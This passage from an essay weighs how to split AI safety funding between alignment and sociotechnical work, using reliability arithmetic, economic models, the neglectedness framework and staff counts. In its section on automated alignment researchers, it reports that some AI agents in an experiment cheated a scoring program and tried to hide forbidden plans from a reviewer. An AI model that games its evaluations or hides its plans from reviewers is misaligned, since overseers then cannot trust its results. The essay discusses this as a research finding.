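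Supporters of a mixed approach often use both "necessary but insufficient" and "defence in depth", but the two phrases can imply opposite advice about what to improve next. "Necessary but insufficient" describes a chain, which fails if any link fails. "Defence in depth" usually describes backups, because the remaining layers should hold when one fails. If two layers are true backups, neither is strictly necessary. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted controls outside the model among the layers of defence in depth, and Google DeepMind's plan to contain a model whose alignment training has failed has the same structure.

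A real system contains both arrangements. In the hospital, the model and the patient records form a chain, and the dose checker is a backup for part of it. The better investment depends on how much of the danger comes from each arrangement. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the improvement to the strong layer is worth 0.05 in either arrangement. The improvement to the weak layer is worth 0.09 in a chain and 0.01 with a backup, which averages 0.05 if exactly half the danger comes from chains. If more than half does, the weak layer is the better investment, and if less than half does, the strong one is. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example and Irving's superintelligence would probably lead to different estimates of that proportion.

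*Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*, another forum post, combines the two ideas in one informal model. It assumes that deploying unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work, would almost certainly kill everyone. In the model, humanity needs 100 "pillar points" from technical alignment, cautious decisions about deployment, and coordination between those able to deploy AGI. Either 90, 5 and 5 or 33, 33 and 34 would be enough. The pillars can therefore partly substitute for one another, but each usually needs some minimum. Success on one can also make another easier. For example, a foolproof way to read an AI's intentions would make deployment decisions much easier, because everyone could see whether the system was aligned.

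The required minimum could greatly change the budget. In a made-up case, an alignment point costs $4 million and any other point costs $1 million. If alignment needs at least 5 points, the cheapest way to reach 100 points gives it 17% of the money. If it needs at least 40, its share is 73%. According to the post, nobody knows what the minimum looks like, which makes it hard to set priorities.

### Layers that fail together

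Multiplying failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and proposes multiplying the rates, then correcting the result where failures are not independent.

Adding safety techniques can reduce risk much less when they tend to fail in the same cases. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always fail in the same cases, that rises to one time in ten, so nine of the techniques add nothing.

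If two backups fail 10% and 50% of the time, and harm occurs only when both fail, the chance of harm is 5% when their failures are independent. It rises to 10% if the weaker backup fails whenever the stronger one does, and improving the weaker one then doesn't help unless it fixes some of those shared failures. If the two never fail together, there is no harm. In a chain, where both links must work, shared failures help slightly because they leave fewer cases where only one link is broken. With the same failure rates, the chance that both links work rises from 45% to 50% if the stronger link fails only when the weaker one does.

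Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest over a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances. They checked seven alignment techniques against seven general ways a technique might fail, and tentatively found that the techniques' failures overlap considerably. They left out monitoring, governance and sociotechnical measures, but call these promising because they are so different from the techniques they compared.

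This is a better argument for sociotechnical work than a general appeal to defence in depth, because it explains why the next layer should be a different kind of measure. But different kinds of measures can still share a cause of failure. One of the seven is an unwillingness to bear the extra cost of making a system safe. A company in a hurry might skip both a slow training method and an outside audit. Another is a sudden jump in what AI can do, which could defeat a model's training and leave regulators unprepared at the same time. Dung and Mai's analysis is also theoretical, and they describe how techniques would fail in new conditions as inherently uncertain.

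Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence using programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites this experiment alongside a newer one by Nogueira and colleagues, who used twelve AI models, 224 programming problems and five programming languages. Combining five AI-written programs by majority vote gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have given.

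If programs written by different AI models share so many errors, a second AI model that checks the hospital agent's drafts may catch fewer errors than its own failure rate suggests. A pharmacist is more likely to make different mistakes from the agent's. But a pharmacist who relies on the agent's summary of the patient's notes could be misled when that summary is wrong. Adding a person makes the layers independent only if the person has another source of information and enough time to use it.

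### Weak-link models

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the result. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Expected output depends on the product of the probabilities that each worker performs well, which extends the chain S = q1 × q2 to more links. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* similarly argues that a problem at any point in a production chain can greatly reduce output, and that this helps explain why some countries are so much richer than others.

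Kremer showed that under these conditions, skilled workers end up working with one another, so his theory is relevant to the placement of talent as well as money. Suppose two companies each need an alignment team and a deployment team. One team of each kind succeeds 90% of the time, and the other two teams succeed 50% of the time. If both teams must succeed for a company's product to be safe, putting the strong teams together gives an expected 1.06 safe products (0.81 + 0.25), while separating them gives 0.90. If either team can prevent harm by itself, separating the strong teams is better because it reduces the expected number of harmful products from 0.26 to 0.10.

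But the case for putting the strong teams together depends on measuring success by the number of safe products. If a failure at either company could be a catastrophe for everyone, the aim is for both companies to be safe. In a chain, this requires all four teams to succeed, and the probability of that is about 20% however they are paired. So Kremer's matching result gives little reason to concentrate talent in one place for the most serious AI risks, though it explains a good deal about firms and wages.

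In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that the supply of a public good, which benefits a whole community, sometimes depends on the smallest contribution ("weakest-link") or the largest ("best-shot"), rather than on the sum of all contributions, which economists had traditionally used. For example, a sea wall that several landowners build in sections protects the land only as well as its lowest section, while a vaccine may need only one laboratory to succeed.

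The weakest-link rule is the same as fixed proportions in the CES function. A funder who believed safety worked this way would raise the lagging kind of work to the level of the other, then increase both together. Equal levels may require unequal budgets, since one kind of progress may cost four times as much as the other. Under the best-shot rule, a funder would put everything into the more promising kind. Cornes and Hartley (2006) analysed both rules alongside a generalised form of the CES function, which covers cases in between. These intermediate cases seem closer to AI safety, where a weak control usually reduces protection without removing all of it.

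The rules also affect whether people contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, report experiments in which participants took turns to contribute. As theory predicts, participants free-rode (relied on others' contributions) least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. If AI developers and hospitals regard their safety measures as backups for each other, each has some reason to leave the expense to the other. If they think safety depends on the weaker measure, each has more reason to pay, because skimping would waste the other's effort. The experiments involved simple contributions in a laboratory, so they at most suggest how companies would behave.

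### Recent models of safety spending

A few papers from 2025 and 2026 model AI safety spending mathematically. Perhaps the closest to the question of shares is *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026). In its model, a defender decides how much to spend on finding a system's flaws in advance and how much on repairing the damage after a break-in. An attacker sees these choices and then decides how hard to search for a way in.

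The defender can look for flaws with automated tests or human testers. Their contributions add up, so the defender does best to buy whichever finds flaws more cheaply. But discovery and repair multiply, and the attacker gives up once the product of their rates reaches a threshold. That threshold is higher when a successful attack is worth more and lower when searching costs more.

If discovery and repair both need to increase, the cheapest way to reach the threshold is to bring total spending on each to the same level, counting the value of existing capacity. This is the Cobb-Douglas rule with equal weights, and it holds whatever the unit costs. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical cases, the total for each is about 2.19 units of cost. Repair's existing capacity is worth more than discovery's, so about 62% of the new money goes to discovery.

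When defence is expensive, reaching the threshold may not be worthwhile, and the best choice can be to accept some attacks and improve only discovery, only repair or neither. In another numerical case, the defender funds both but one attack in three still succeeds, and the best split is about one-third for discovery and two-thirds for repair. While attacks continue, faster repair lowers the value of extra discovery, so the two are substitutes even though both receive money. Majumdar and Chavan call their parameters illustrative. Their categories also don't match alignment and sociotechnical work, because a repair might be more safety training, a new filter or tighter permissions.

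*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the long-run level of alignment as T/(T + ηΔ), where T is the amount of oversight, Δ is the gap between what AI can do and what people can check, and η is a constant. Governance measures such as liability and insurance narrow the gap, which raises alignment for a given amount of oversight. In this formula, oversight and narrowing the gap can be either complements or substitutes, depending on their levels.

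Differentiating the formula shows that a narrower gap makes extra oversight more valuable only when the level of alignment is below one half. If T is 1 and ηΔ falls from 3 to 2, the marginal value of oversight rises from about 0.19 to 0.22. If T is 3 and ηΔ falls from 1 to 0.5, the marginal value falls from about 0.06 to 0.04. When the gap is large relative to oversight, narrowing it lets overseers achieve more with each hour, but once alignment is high, they have little left to correct. If AI safety resembles this formula at all, the two kinds of work could be complements while alignment is low and become substitutes as it improves.

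Other models concern who will pay for safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the developer of a general-purpose model and the specialists who later adapt it, each investing in their own interest, and finds that a weak minimum standard can make the result less safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also models a developer and the firms that use its model, but finds that minimum standards at either stage increase investment. These conflicting results suggest that the effect of a rule on one layer depends heavily on how the companies share costs and revenue. A funder who strengthens one layer may likewise cause somebody else to spend more or less on another.

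*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the broader choice of how a company divides its computing power among research that makes AI more capable, research that makes it safer, and service to customers. Extra safety research can take computing power from customers or from capability research. Which source is better changes at a threshold that depends on how much of the computing power customers could use once capability research was finished. Gan also lists earlier proposals for shares, including a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The model and these proposals address how much safety should get in total, but not how to divide that total between alignment and sociotechnical work.

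*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) examines whether competition would discourage firms from using AI agents that divert resources to tasks of their own, and whether a government could improve matters by curbing investment in AI. It, too, does not model safety as the product of two budgets.

### The missing measurements

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of α or σ for alignment and sociotechnical work. Economists have long had such estimates for capital and labour, and *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions* (Nerlove, 1967) surveyed those available at the time. Economists could make these estimates by comparing firms, industries or years in which wages, the cost of capital and output differed. AI safety has no agreed measure of output, especially for preventing a catastrophe that has never happened, and the price of a unit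 of progress is mostly guesswork.

The shares people recommend also don't determine the missing numbers. Suppose an expert wants two-thirds of the money to go to alignment and thinks progress there costs four times as much as sociotechnical progress. If σ is 0.5, this implies equal weights for both kinds of work. If σ is 2, it implies a weight of about 0.74 for alignment. Another expert could recommend the same budget for the opposite reason, and the two would disagree as soon as the cost of alignment research changed.

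## Arguments from neglectedness and tractability

Nobody has measured how alignment and sociotechnical work combine, so many funders choose between them using a rougher method. They ask how important a problem is, how few resources it already receives, and how much of it extra resources would solve. People on both sides of the dispute reason this way but reach opposite conclusions, largely because they count other people's spending differently.

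### Three ratios

Coefficient Giving created this framework, and 80,000 Hours made it more exact with help from staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the good that an extra dollar does into three parts, which one can write as ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

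From left to right, the ratios measure importance, tractability and neglectedness. As a made-up example, suppose fully solving a problem would prevent 10,000 deaths and doubling its resources would solve 5% of it. If the problem now receives $20 million a year, an extra $1 million would increase its resources by 5%, solve about 0.25% of the problem and prevent 25 deaths. If it already received $200 million, the same amount would prevent only two or three deaths.

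80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean a tenfold difference, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors. The totals for two problems must differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference, before it is reasonably confident that one is better to work on. It considers a gap of three points or less a close call.

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* illustrates neglectedness with two diseases. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times as much research money, so tuberculosis gets about a twelfth as much per death. Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has come to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it found hard to predict a few years ahead. In its global health work, it has used importance, neglectedness and tractability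 together with the rule that the last dollar should do equal good everywhere. The same rule gives the best split between two inputs.

### How fast returns diminish

Neglectedness matters because returns usually diminish. 80,000 Hours thinks they most likely diminish logarithmically, so every doubling of resources brings the same benefit. If the benefit is c × log R, where R is resources and c is a constant, the next dollar is worth c/R. A field with ten times the money gets a tenth as much from its next dollar.

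*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) provides part of the theory. A funder may have no idea whether a problem will take $1 million or $1 billion to solve. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of success.

Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems in a whole field range fairly evenly in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, and that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. A field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. Researchers who start with the easiest would spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten, for about the same benefit each time.

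Cotton-Barratt found some support for this in data. For example, the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has been roughly linear over time, although spending has risen exponentially. But the rule is less reliable near the beginning and end of a field. Roland Wagner-Döbler, whom Cotton-Barratt cites, compared the number of first-rate contributors in scientific fields with the total number, and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. Under a square-root rule, a field with ten times the money gets about a third as much from its next dollar, instead of the tenth it would get under a logarithmic rule. Alignment and AI governance are both young fields, so neglectedness may be a weaker guide to them than to medicine. But it is unclear how well a count of first-rate contributors measures progress.

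The theory for whole fields also does not cover cases where one discovery is worth far more than the next best. If alignment research is mainly a search for one method that will work on superintelligence, a funder should probably treat it as a single problem of unknown difficulty.

### Scores that depend on each other

The framework scores each problem separately, which causes trouble when the value of solving one depends on the state of the other. Suppose safety requires both sound models and sound institutions, with independent probabilities of 50% and 40%. The chance of safety is then 20%. Solving alignment would raise it by 20 percentage points, and solving the institutional problem would raise it by 30. Solving both would raise it by 80, far more than the 50 points from adding the separate gains. If the chance of sound institutions rose from 40% to 80%, the importance of alignment would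 double to 40 points without any change in the models.

If either sound models or sound institutions were enough for safety, each would be a backup for the other, and the same chances would leave a 30% risk of harm. Solving either problem would remove all of that risk, so each would score 30 percentage points, and adding the scores would give 60 points when the risk can fall by only 30.

A small funder can still use the framework by scoring each problem assuming work on the other stays at its present level. These scores go out of date as other people spend money, and they are a poor basis for planning the whole field's budget. *Doing Prioritization Better* notes that comparing different causes can reveal synergies between them, but requires complex assumptions and compromises on measurement.

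How much weight neglectedness should have also depends on how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If sociotechnical work is at a tenth of the level of alignment work, logarithmic returns make its next unit ten times as valuable, other things equal. The CES function gives the same factor only when the elasticity of substitution is 1. At 0.5 the factor is 100, and at 2 it is about three. The framework's usual treatment of neglectedness therefore implicitly assumes an elasticity of 1.

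### Other criticisms and the replies

*Against neglectedness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the formula itself because the middle terms cancel, so any other quantities could replace them. A reader replied that splitting the total is useful in practice because people find the separate factors easier to estimate and compare. The formula also fails for a problem that nobody works on, since any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. The same reader thought this rarely matters, because most contributions are small compared with existing resources.

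Another reader showed that the formula can undervalue a gift even when all its inputs are right. In the reader's example, each person in a poor village already receives $2,000, which brings 9 units of well-being. A total of $3,000 would bring 12 units, $4,000 would bring 14, and ending the person's poverty would bring 15. Doubling the aid to $4,000 would add 5 units, which is a third of the problem. A gift of $1,000 is half of that doubling, so the formula values it at 15 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 2.5 units. The gift would actually add 3 units, from 9 to 12. The formula's value is too low because it counts both halves of the doubling equally, although the first half does more good than the second.

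A more serious objection for AI safety is that some problems bring little benefit until somebody has solved every part. If half of an alignment method does nothing to restrain a superintelligence, the dollars that complete the method are worth as much as those that began it, and a crowded field may be closer to success.

A crowded field may also be a sign that its problem is worth working on, since people who choose sensibly within a field might also choose their field sensibly. One reply to *Against neglectedness* was that even people who choose at random will take some of the best opportunities. Another was that work in a crowded field is more likely to be work that someone else would have done anyway. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons. Developers might neglect a line of alignment theory because it won't earn money,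 which is a bad reason from society's point of view, or because they have good evidence that it won't work.

*Responding to Various criticisms of the ITN Framework*, a rough draft from October 2025, suggests that many critics attack the informal version of the framework. It considers adding terms for correlations but finds the resulting formulas too unwieldy to use. That seems right, and it leaves the framework as a way to organise guesses.

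How neglected a field appears can also depend on whether one counts money or staff. 80,000 Hours scores a problem by whichever input is more plentiful, so one with $10 billion a year and 1,000 workers counts as crowded. A reply to *Against neglectedness* suggested measuring effective resources as the square root of money times the square root of talent, so that more money without more people makes an extra person more productive. If the benefit is also logarithmic in effective resources, that advantage cancels out, and the value of an extra person depends only on how many people the field already has. A donor could then reasonably avoid a field with plenty of money but few people, while a researcher could reasonably join it.

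### Neglected compared with what?

Supporters of sociotechnical work, such as Lazar and Nelson, often compare it with safety research at the big AI companies. Supporters of alignment can point out that spending on alignment research is tiny compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable. Resolution's founders make a narrower comparison, between rigorous alignment research meant for much stronger systems and the mostly experimental work that companies favour.

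All of these claims can be true at once. The table uses one set of made-up annual budgets throughout.

| Comparison | Spending, $ million | Looks more neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical research and all alignment research | 100 and 950 | Sociotechnical research |
| All alignment research and research on AI capabilities | 950 and 100,000 | Alignment research |
| Long-horizon alignment research and sociotechnical research | 50 and 100 | Long-horizon alignment research |
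| All alignment research, and sociotechnical work including regulators and company compliance staff | 950 and 3,000 | Alignment research |

The comparison with capabilities is the least useful for deciding how to divide resources between alignment and sociotechnical work. Capabilities spending doesn't fund alignment work, so it doesn't use up the good opportunities there. It may bring the danger closer, which is a reason to spend more on safety in general, but in this example sociotechnical research is even smaller than alignment research.

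The other comparisons depend on how people define each problem. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, as malaria does against global health, and that a motivated person can change a problem's score by redefining it. For example, reporting near misses with AI agents in hospitals would probably look more neglected than either alignment or governance. This is a reason to look at that project, but it doesn't show that governance as a whole deserves more than alignment.

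By 80,000 Hours' standard, even a large gap in spending may not settle much. If alignment gets nine times as much money as sociotechnical research, sociotechnical research scores about 1.9 points higher on neglectedness, which is well within the range of a close call. Someone who thought alignment was ten times as important, or ten times as tractable, would still prefer alignment.

### How much of the developers' work counts

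Suppose AI developers spend $900 million a year on alignment, a philanthropist has $100 million, and both think alignment merits 70% of the total. By their standard, alignment should get $700 million of the combined $1 billion. The developers already spend more than that, so the philanthropist should put all $100 million into sociotechnical work.

But perhaps only a tenth of the developers' work addresses the problem the philanthropist cares about. That tenth is worth $90 million, so the relevant total is $190 million, and alignment's 70% share is $133 million. The philanthropist should then give $43 million to alignment and $57 million to sociotechnical work. In general, if a fraction c of the developers' work counts, the gift to alignment is 70 − 270c, in millions of dollars, until it reaches zero.

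| Share of developers' work that counts | Gift to alignment, $ million | Gift to sociotechnical work, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 |
| 5% | 56.5 | 43.5 |
| 10% | 43 | 57 |
| 20% | 16 | 84 |
| 26% or more | 0 | 100 |

Two philanthropists who agree on the ideal split can therefore spend their money very differently. Much of the current dispute is about c, the fraction of developers' work that counts. The ideal split still matters, since a philanthropist who thought alignment should get 90% would give it $45 million even if half of the developers' work counted.

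How the philanthropist classifies system controls can reverse the answer. Suppose all the developers' work counts, but $300 million of it goes to monitoring and other controls, which the philanthropist groups with sociotechnical work. Alignment then has $600 million, so it should get the entire gift.

There are good reasons to discount developers' work. Some of it makes current products more reliable but may, as Irving fears, fail on stronger systems. Other developers also cannot use results that a company keeps secret. But developers have the newest models and the most computing power, and they publish some of their results. A discount of 90% seems hard to justify without looking at what they produce.

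80,000 Hours makes a related distinction between direct effort on a problem and indirect effort, such as research that companies do for profit. It usually counts only direct effort as spending, then lowers its estimate of tractability because indirect effort has already taken some of the easier opportunities. It would also accept a weighted count, such as one using the fraction c, if the funder applied it consistently.

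The adjustment to tractability can be large and is easy to forget. Suppose non-profits spend $100 million on alignment and developers spend $900 million on equally useful work. Doubling the non-profits' spending raises the total from $1 billion to $1.1 billion. With logarithmic returns, this brings only about 14% of the benefit of doubling the total. A funder who ignored the developers' money when judging neglectedness, and then assumed the full benefit of a doubling, would overrate alignment about sevenfold.

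Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has also changed its wording on whose money to count. It used to prefer causes that got less attention from others, "particularly other major philanthropists", but its current criteria also name businesses and governments. Under the newer wording, a funder can hardly leave out the developers' alignment teams, but it would also have to count what hospitals and regulators spend on making AI safe.

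Cotton-Barratt points out that research nobody does now will probably be done later, so much of the value of funding it comes from getting the results sooner. If developers would start the same alignment project in two years anyway, a grant today brings the results forward by about two years. That could be worth a great deal if superintelligence arrives during those years, but very little if it arrives in 2050.

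### Where extra effort brings progress

Alignment researchers can test many of their ideas quickly. For example, public benchmarks exist for deception and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. A funder can see within months whether a grant improved the scores. The case for alignment's tractability is strongest for failures like these, which researchers can already recognise.

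It is weaker for the problems that worry Irving. He co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which argues that alignment research includes important tasks without clear criteria for success, and that people struggle to supervise many of them. If AI agents do this research, their results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then train the next model and wrongly believe they had aligned it. Good benchmark results could make this worse by making everyone more confident.

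Governance has slower and less predictable feedback. 80,000 Hours lists political advocacy among the areas where ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis is extremely hard, because circumstances keep shifting. Coefficient Giving says that a cause that looks intractable in its second year may become tractable by its fifth. It cites its early support for the movement to build more housing in American cities, which later won major reforms in New York and California. This is a single success chosen by the funder, so it shows that patience can work but not how often it does.

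Governments can also repeal a law or stop enforcing it. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of winning a law that would remove a fifth of the risk, and the law has a 50% chance of surviving until it is needed. In expectation the campaign removes 1% of the risk, half of what an estimate that ignored repeal would give. It could still be excellent value if it is cheap. Alignment results can be lost too, because a company may train a model further and undo an earlier fix, but a published method remains available to anyone who wants to use it.

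Assurance depends on access to the models being audited. Even with an unlimited budget, auditors can learn only so much about a model that its developer won't let them examine, and nobody outside the company can compare a model with its unreleased earlier versions without permission. Extra money for auditors may therefore achieve little until a law or contract gives them access, and a great deal afterwards. A funder who judged assurance by its results before then would underrate it, and might do better to pay for campaigning for access first.

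### Automated alignment researchers

Recent experiments suggest that some alignment research is becoming much cheaper. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to find training methods to mitigate ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

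Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one problem at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, and trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results and repeated the process until progress stopped, for up to 48 hours. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or see the test questions, and the program rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

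The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had not been told about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison is unequal because the people submitted each idea once, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the results as a head-to-head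 comparison.

The agents were still far cheaper, at about $4 an hour to run compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people on another open problem, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

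In an early test of that arrangement on a commercial model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished Opus scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. Because the gap in ability was small, this is only weak evidence about supervising a system far more capable than its supervisor.

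Chen and colleagues limit their claims to problems that researchers can measure, which excludes unknown failures because agents have no benchmark to improve on. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also warn that some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would slow experiments and could make alignment progress lag behind capabilities.

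The results can support either a smaller or a larger share for alignment, depending on how easily one kind of work can replace the other. In the earlier example, where costs differed fourfold, equalizing them would cut alignment's best share from 67% to 50% if substitution is difficult, but raise it from 20% to 50% if substitution is easy.

A project's total cost also falls by less than the hourly rate does. If researchers' time makes up 60% of the cost and computing the rest, replacing every $150 hour with a $4 hour cuts the total by about 58%. The saving is smaller where people still have to define the problem and check the answer.

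Extra alignment money may now do the most good if it goes to those human tasks. Wen and colleagues say that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so cheap agents could let the field use money it previously could not. *Can we safely automate alignment research* expects automated researchers to do a huge amount of work on testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI research. Funders could then pay human experts to work on the questions without benchmarks, which would keep the money in alignment but move it to a different kind of project.

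Automated research also needs supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring. As companies hand more alignment research to agents, independent checks on that research become more valuable, which favours assurance.

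A philanthropist's best gift to alignment also depends on who benefits from the lower cost. Developers own the agents and have a commercial reason to fix failures that customers notice. Suppose that in the earlier example automation doubles the part of their work that counts, from $90 million to $180 million, while the philanthropist's money buys no more than before. The best gift then falls from $43 million to $16 million. If automation adds only fixes for failures that the philanthropist already expected developers to handle, the gift should stay at $43 million.

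## Counts of staff and money

Nobody publishes a full account of what the world spends on either kind of safety work, so the budgets in the earlier examples were made up. The real figures come from one broad list of organisations with estimated staff numbers, announcements by a few large funders, and several collections of grants. Depending on the source, technical work gets between just under half and almost nine-tenths of the resources.

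### Staff at AI safety organisations

The broadest staff count appears to be McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time workers make one) were doing technical AI safety work and about 500 were doing non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His earlier estimate for 2022 was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs, so the technical share appears to have fallen from 75% to 55% in three years.

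He found the organisations by searching the web, partly with an AI research tool. For each one, he looked at its team page, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its published work. He calls the resulting number "an intuitive guess". His original lists gave 620 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs, and a later revision gave 604 and 500.

One reader, who does technical safety research at a university, objected that McAleese had really counted people at AI safety organisations, and that many academics work on safety without belonging to one or using the label. The reader suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at American centres for "responsible AI". McAleese agreed that his count left out people such as a language model researcher who spends half the week on alignment methods.

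Counting academics could raise the total for either side. McAleese found 45 researchers on Google Scholar with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these tags themselves, and many may also do other work, but 300 is large compared with 500 non-technical FTEs.

Other readers thought McAleese had counted too many people at broad institutes. The original list gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, whose subjects range from AI policy to the humanities. One of its researchers guessed that a quarter of them worked on the risks McAleese had in mind, and expected a similar share at the Ada Lovelace Institute. Counting only a quarter of the staff at each institute would remove 30 FTEs and raise the technical share from 56% to 57%.

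The figures for AI developers could matter much more. The technical list has 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, or 90 in total. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and that he could be underestimating them. If the four companies had four times as many people as listed, the technical share would be 65%. The non-technical list has a similar gap, with ten people each at OpenAI and DeepMind and none at Anthropic.

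The fall in the technical share since 2022 may not be real. According to the founding dates in the original lists, organisations that existed in 2022 account for about 400 of the technical FTEs and 290 of the non-technical FTEs. If each had been its current size in 2022, the technical share that year would have been about 58%, almost the same as in 2025. Many of them have grown, so this overstates the totals for 2022, but it suggests that the earlier estimate of 100 non-technical staff missed many people.

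A reader noticed that McAleese's estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 had also risen, from below 50 to above 100 in his new data. The reader suggested that if each update adds people who had already been in the field for years, the 2025 count might also be too low by 50–100%. McAleese attributed the change partly to a longer list of organisations and partly to a simpler model that uses each organisation's current size for every past year.

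Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026, and parts of the 2025 count are out of date. It lists 50 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute has since recruited more than 100, according to *The Alignment Project*, its page for grant applicants.

### Where the evaluators belong

McAleese's two lists do not match the division between alignment and sociotechnical work. His technical list has a category for evaluations, with 31 FTEs at METR, 19 at Apollo Research and 50 at the AI Security Institute. METR measures what AI agents can do, and Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour. Much of these organisations' work is assurance, which counts as sociotechnical work even when machine learning engineers do it.

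Reclassifying these 100 people as non-technical changes the totals from 620 technical and 489 non-technical staff to 520 and 589, which makes the non-technical group the larger one.

| How to classify the original lists | Technical FTEs | Sociotechnical FTEs | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As McAleese divided them | 620 | 489 | 56% |
| Move all evaluators | 520 | 589 | 47% |
| Move all evaluators except half of those at the AI Security Institute | 545 | 564 | 49% |
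| Move all evaluators, and leave out controls and security | 484 | 589 | 45% |

The third row is included because the institute also has alignment researchers. The fourth row excludes 36 people from the technical side because they work mostly on system controls, which belong to neither side. They come from the categories for AI control, AI security and monitoring of models' written reasoning.

A better count would not necessarily bring people closer to agreement. If the AI Security Institute turned out to have 100 technical staff instead of 50, someone who counts them as technical work would put the technical share at 58% instead of 56%, while someone who counts them as assurance would put it at 45% instead of 47%.

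Some organisations don't fit wholly on either side. Epoch AI, which collects data and makes forecasts about AI, has 5 people on the technical list and 20 on the non-technical list. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has 15 people on the non-technical list, although it funds both kinds of work.

Not all of the 484 people left in the fourth row do alignment research. At least 48 belong to MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train researchers or give them somewhere to work. Without those 48 people, the technical share would be 43%.

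### Coefficient Giving's totals

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its giving to all causes in 2025 was a little over $1 billion, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

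These sums are commitments, and some cover several years. Redwood Research, which works mainly on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will get $68 million over three years. So the field will spend some of the 2026 money in 2027 or later.

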